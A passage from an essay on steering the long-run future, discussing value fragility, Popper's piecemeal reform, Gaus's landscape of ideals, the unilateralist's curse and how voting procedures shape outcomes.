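Yudkowsky's claim that losing one part of human value could make the future worthless seems to leave little room for such tolerance. Following this idea in *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith supposes that some very powerful agent will eventually rearrange the whole universe to suit its values, and that even slightly wrong values would then ruin everything. His uncomfortable conclusion is that we couldn't trust an AI with that power unless its values matched ours almost exactly.

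But people's values differ too. In a 2024 lecture at Stanford, Carlsmith observed that writers on AI risk often treat humanity as a single team, although the same argument applies to differences between humans. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of a perfect experience, or with happiness in a simulation, and Yudkowsky regards both as disasters. By this reasoning, each of us could trust only our present self to rule the universe, not other people or even our later selves, since a book or a love affair might change what we value.

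Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky accepts this conclusion. Carlsmith wants to show that the premises lead to it unless some further consideration blocks the inference. One such consideration is that small differences in values may matter less than the argument assumes. He cites Katja Grace's comparison with faces. A face without a nose hardly looks human, but programs that learn to draw faces almost never leave it out. Whether value is fragile in practice therefore depends on which mistakes are likely.

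The argument also assumes that one agent ends up with all the power. People have never had identical values, and they can live together partly because checks and balances stop any of them from becoming a dictator. Dividing power isn't enough, since a universe split among AIs that only wanted to make paperclips, staples or drawing pins would still be worthless. But people with good values need only enough power to protect themselves and what they care about.

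One reader of the essay made a similar point about population growth. Every birth adds someone whose values differ from ours and slightly reduces our share of power. Yet few of us would think that a larger share alone would make us better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of eight billion.

Even someone who believes that value is extremely fragile may do better by sharing the universe than by fighting for control of it. Suppose ten equally strong groups each think a universe under their own control is worth 100, and one under anybody else's control is worth 0. If they fight, each group has a 10% chance of getting 100, for an expected value of 10. Dividing the universe equally also gives each group 10, if value is proportional to resources. If the fight would destroy a fifth of the resources, the expected value of fighting falls to 8, so a group should fight only if it thinks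 its chance of winning is above 12.5%. Several groups may be overconfident enough to fight anyway.

Fear of competition can also lead people to favour central control. Carlsmith discusses "Meditations on Moloch", an essay in which the blogger Scott Alexander argues that unrestrained competition rewards whoever is most willing to sacrifice good things for power. Alexander's remedy is a "Gardener" who would have authority over the entire universe and protect human values. *Longtermism and the Ethics of Intergenerational Meddling*, a short forum essay, uses the same image for nearly the opposite idea. Its gardener tends the soil without knowing what will bloom, whereas an architect fixes the design. Alexander's Gardener might end destructive competition, but nobody could remove it if its values were wrong.

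### Mistaken aims

People who steer with good intentions can easily be wrong. The same forum essay gives the example that if people in the nineteenth century had been able to set our values, they might have made colonial rule and the gender roles of their time permanent.

The philosopher Karl Popper explained in a 1940 lecture why ambitious plans make such mistakes hard to correct. leontrolski's *Karl Popper on rewrites* (2022) reprints the lecture, partly to warn programmers who like to tear down old software and start again. Popper contrasted the utopian engineer, who plans an entire ideal society and then works out how to build it, with the piecemeal engineer, who looks for the worst existing evils. The piecemeal engineer changes one institution at a time, such as health insurance or the courts.

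Popper thought people could agree about suffering much more easily than about an ideal, because those who suffer can judge for themselves. Small reforms also do limited damage if they fail, and people can see what went wrong. Rebuilding a whole society inconveniences so many people that the planners have to ignore complaints, including those that show the plan isn't working.

A plan on that scale also takes longer than a lifetime, and the planners' successors may want something else. If each of five successive governments has an 80% chance of keeping to the plan, the chance that all of them do is 33%. If a later government changes the goal halfway, the sacrifices people have already made may have taken society further from the new goal.

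In *The Open Society as an Enemy*, the philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander (2024) supports Popper's doubts about planners' knowledge with Soviet examples. Planners judged success partly by how much raw material factories used, so factories made bigger sofas, and chandeliers so heavy they might tear loose from the ceiling. Funeral directors had to produce as many coffins as the plan predicted, even if fewer people died.

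Some critics think that a sufficiently glorious goal is dangerous in itself. In FARSIGHT's *Treacherous Utopia*, the philosopher Émile Torres compares longtermism to earlier utopian movements, including the one behind the Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China, which Torres says killed more than 30 million people. Anders Sandberg answers that religion, environmentalism and the search for justice have also led to harm, and that critics should look at what longtermists actually propose. This is a fair reply to a general condemnation, but each proposal still raises Popper's questions of who would hear the complaints and whether anyone could stop the project.

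His own method has a weakness when applied to the far future. Piecemeal reformers learn by observing results, but they can observe only the first few decades of a reform meant to last 10,000 years.

### Where small reforms stop

Alexander agrees that people can't plan a whole society but denies that reforming one thing at a time is the only alternative, because some problems are so closely connected that people have to tackle them together. He borrows an image from evolutionary biology and treats every possible society as a point on a landscape, with better societies on higher ground. People who only take small steps uphill will stop at the top of the nearest hill, even if there is a mountain across the valley.

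Suppose a country with petrol cars scores 50. If it builds charging points without switching to electric cars, it wastes money and scores 40. If it switches to electric cars without building charging points, it strands its drivers and also scores 40. If it does both, it scores 80. A reformer who makes one change at a time, and reverses whatever makes things worse, will never get past 50. Making both changes together is still far less ambitious than rebuilding society.

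The philosopher Gerald Gaus used the same kind of landscape to warn against pursuing distant ideals. In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), he described "the Choice", which a society faces when it can make a clear improvement by moving in one direction but its ideal lies in the other. Gaus argued that we know much more about societies similar to our own than about very different ones. People who pursue the ideal may therefore give up an improvement they understand for one they can hardly describe.

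Suppose a familiar reform would raise a society from 50 to 60. Moving towards the ideal would eventually raise it to 90 with probability *q*, and otherwise leave it at 40. The ideal is the better bet if 90*q* + 40(1 − *q*) > 60, so *q* must be above 40%. If the society could return to 50 after a failure, *q* would only need to be above 25%. Gaus worries that nobody can estimate *q* for a society unlike any that has ever existed.

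The higher people rate their ideal, the less this worry will restrain them. If the ideal is worth 1,000 instead of 90, they should pursue it whenever *q* is above about 2%, even if failure would leave the society at 40 permanently. So those who think that very good futures are a narrow target, and vastly better than ordinary ones, have the strongest reason to sacrifice nearer improvements, but also the most to lose from a small error in their estimate.

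A poor stopping point does lasting damage only if people can't leave it. A society that accepts the familiar reform can still pursue the ideal later, when it knows more, unless something has locked it in at 60. Until then, the two strategies will often involve the same actions. Preventing a dictatorship, for example, is a good idea whether we want a slightly better society or the best one possible.

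### Acting alone

Even people who all want what is best for everyone can do harm if each of them acts independently. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider an act that any member of a group could carry out. If each member independently has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, the chance that at least one of *N* members goes ahead is

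1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With five members and a *p* of 10%, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. In one of the paper's examples, 20 countries could each cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles. With the same *p*, the chance is 88%.

Nobody in these examples is selfish or biased towards acting, but the most optimistic person decides, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Bostrom and colleagues also give the real case of Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but hadn't. The descendants of Austin's rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

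The opposite happens when any one member can block an act. In Norse mythology, the goddess of the underworld agreed to release the god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him. Only one giantess refused, so he had to stay. Each permanent member of the UN Security Council can similarly veto resolutions.

A group therefore has to consider both kinds of mistake. Suppose each of the five also has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a good act to be harmful. The risks depend on who decides:

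| Rule | A harmful act goes ahead | A good act fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one member can act | 41% | 0.001% |
| One member decides for all | 10% | 10% |
| The majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Majority voting does well here because the members' errors are independent. If all five members relied on the same misleading report, the risk would be 10% under every voting rule. If a harmful act would cause a permanent catastrophe but a good one could wait, requiring unanimity might be worth the delay.

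Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies for the unilateralist's curse. The group can share evidence and discuss it, although this may not produce agreement, and sometimes the disputed act is revealing the evidence. Members can also correct for the curse privately. A member's decision to act makes a difference only if everyone else has decided not to, so each member should ask how good the act is likely to be given that all the others think it is bad.

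In one version of the model, both the true values of possible acts and the errors in people's estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The best policy for two people is that each acts only if their own estimate is above 0.54. For four people, the threshold is 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* adds that whether the curse applies to agents depends on how they reason.

Most people can't do this calculation for a real decision, so the paper also proposes rules for deferring to the group. Members can obey existing laws, hold a majority vote, or, if they can't communicate, act only if they think most of the others would approve. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments on recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources) until they could discuss the dangers. They settled on safety guidelines the following February at a conference in Asilomar,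 California.

Deference can also do harm. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, and most of his colleagues with access to them would probably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their principle. They reply that we may remember the successes of lone dissidents better than their failures, and that people in the past were often too deferential, so a tendency to act alone partly corrected for this.

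That reply is plausible, and it implies that the right amount of deference varies by field. History is also a poor guide to the most extreme cases, because if a lone actor had ever destroyed civilisation, nobody would be around to count it as a failure.

### Who gets a vote

Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote. If only people capable of the act can vote, the result may favour acting, since those who thought it was a bad idea may never have developed the ability. Letting everyone affected by the act vote seems fairer. But a country that intends to go ahead regardless has a weak claim to influence the countries that will abide by the result.

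Nearly everyone affected by an attempt to steer the long-run future doesn't exist yet, so even a unanimous decision among the living would leave them out. Living people could appoint representatives for them, but would have to guess what future people will want.

The curse can also apply across generations. If each of five successive generations has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving the same irreversible act, the chance that one of them does it is again 41%, even if every generation decides by a fair vote. A cautious generation might want to prevent this by making the act impossible for its successors, but it would then be deciding for them in order to protect their right to decide.

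### Steering how people decide

People who want to avoid imposing their values on the future could try to steer its procedures instead of its outcomes, by protecting open debate, dividing power and leaving later generations to make their own choices. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper hoped that the institutions of an "open society" would have the same critical spirit as natural science. Jefferson's expiring laws and MacAskill's viatopia are attempts to leave people room to criticize and correct earlier decisions.

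Setting procedures is milder than steering outcomes, because later people can still reject what the founders wanted. But procedures can favour particular outcomes too. A rule requiring unanimous consent to settle stars, for example, would favour leaving them unsettled.

Even the order in which people vote can matter. Imagine three equal groups who must decide whether to settle a galaxy, study it or leave it alone. They rank the options like this:

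- The first group prefers settling, then studying, then leaving it alone.
- The second prefers studying, then leaving it alone, then settling.
- The third prefers leaving it alone, then settling, then studying.

One majority prefers settling the galaxy to studying it, another prefers studying it to leaving it alone, and a third prefers leaving it alone to settling it. If people vote first between settling and studying, settling wins but then loses to leaving the galaxy alone. If they vote first between studying and leaving it alone, studying wins but then loses to settling. Whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result without changing anyone's mind.

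Open debate is not neutral either. Lewis thought moral traditions could develop only from within, as a great poet changes a language, and that an open mind about the foundations of morality was idiocy. A constitution that put every moral belief up for debate would impose a view he rejected. It would still let his followers live by their tradition and argue for it, which is more freedom than most founders of utopias would give their opponents.

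The founders must also decide whether later generations may abolish the procedure itself. If they may, and each generation has a 1% chance of voting to end open debate for good, there is a 63% chance that one will do so within 100 generations. Forbidding abolition would lock in at least one of the founders' own values. A compromise would be to require two votes, a generation apart. If the votes were independent, this would cut the risk over 100 generations to about 1%. But it would also make people wait a generation to correct an injustice that the founders had written into the constitution.

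Founders who steer procedures therefore still impose values, though thinner ones. They have to decide who counts as a participant, what counts as a fair argument and which powers nobody may hold. Thinner values leave more room for disagreement, but some people will still find them intolerable. For example, a religious community might want to bring up its children never to question its faith. If the founders allow this, the community decides what those children will be able to think. If the founders insist that every child learns about other ways of life, they interfere with what the parents care about most.
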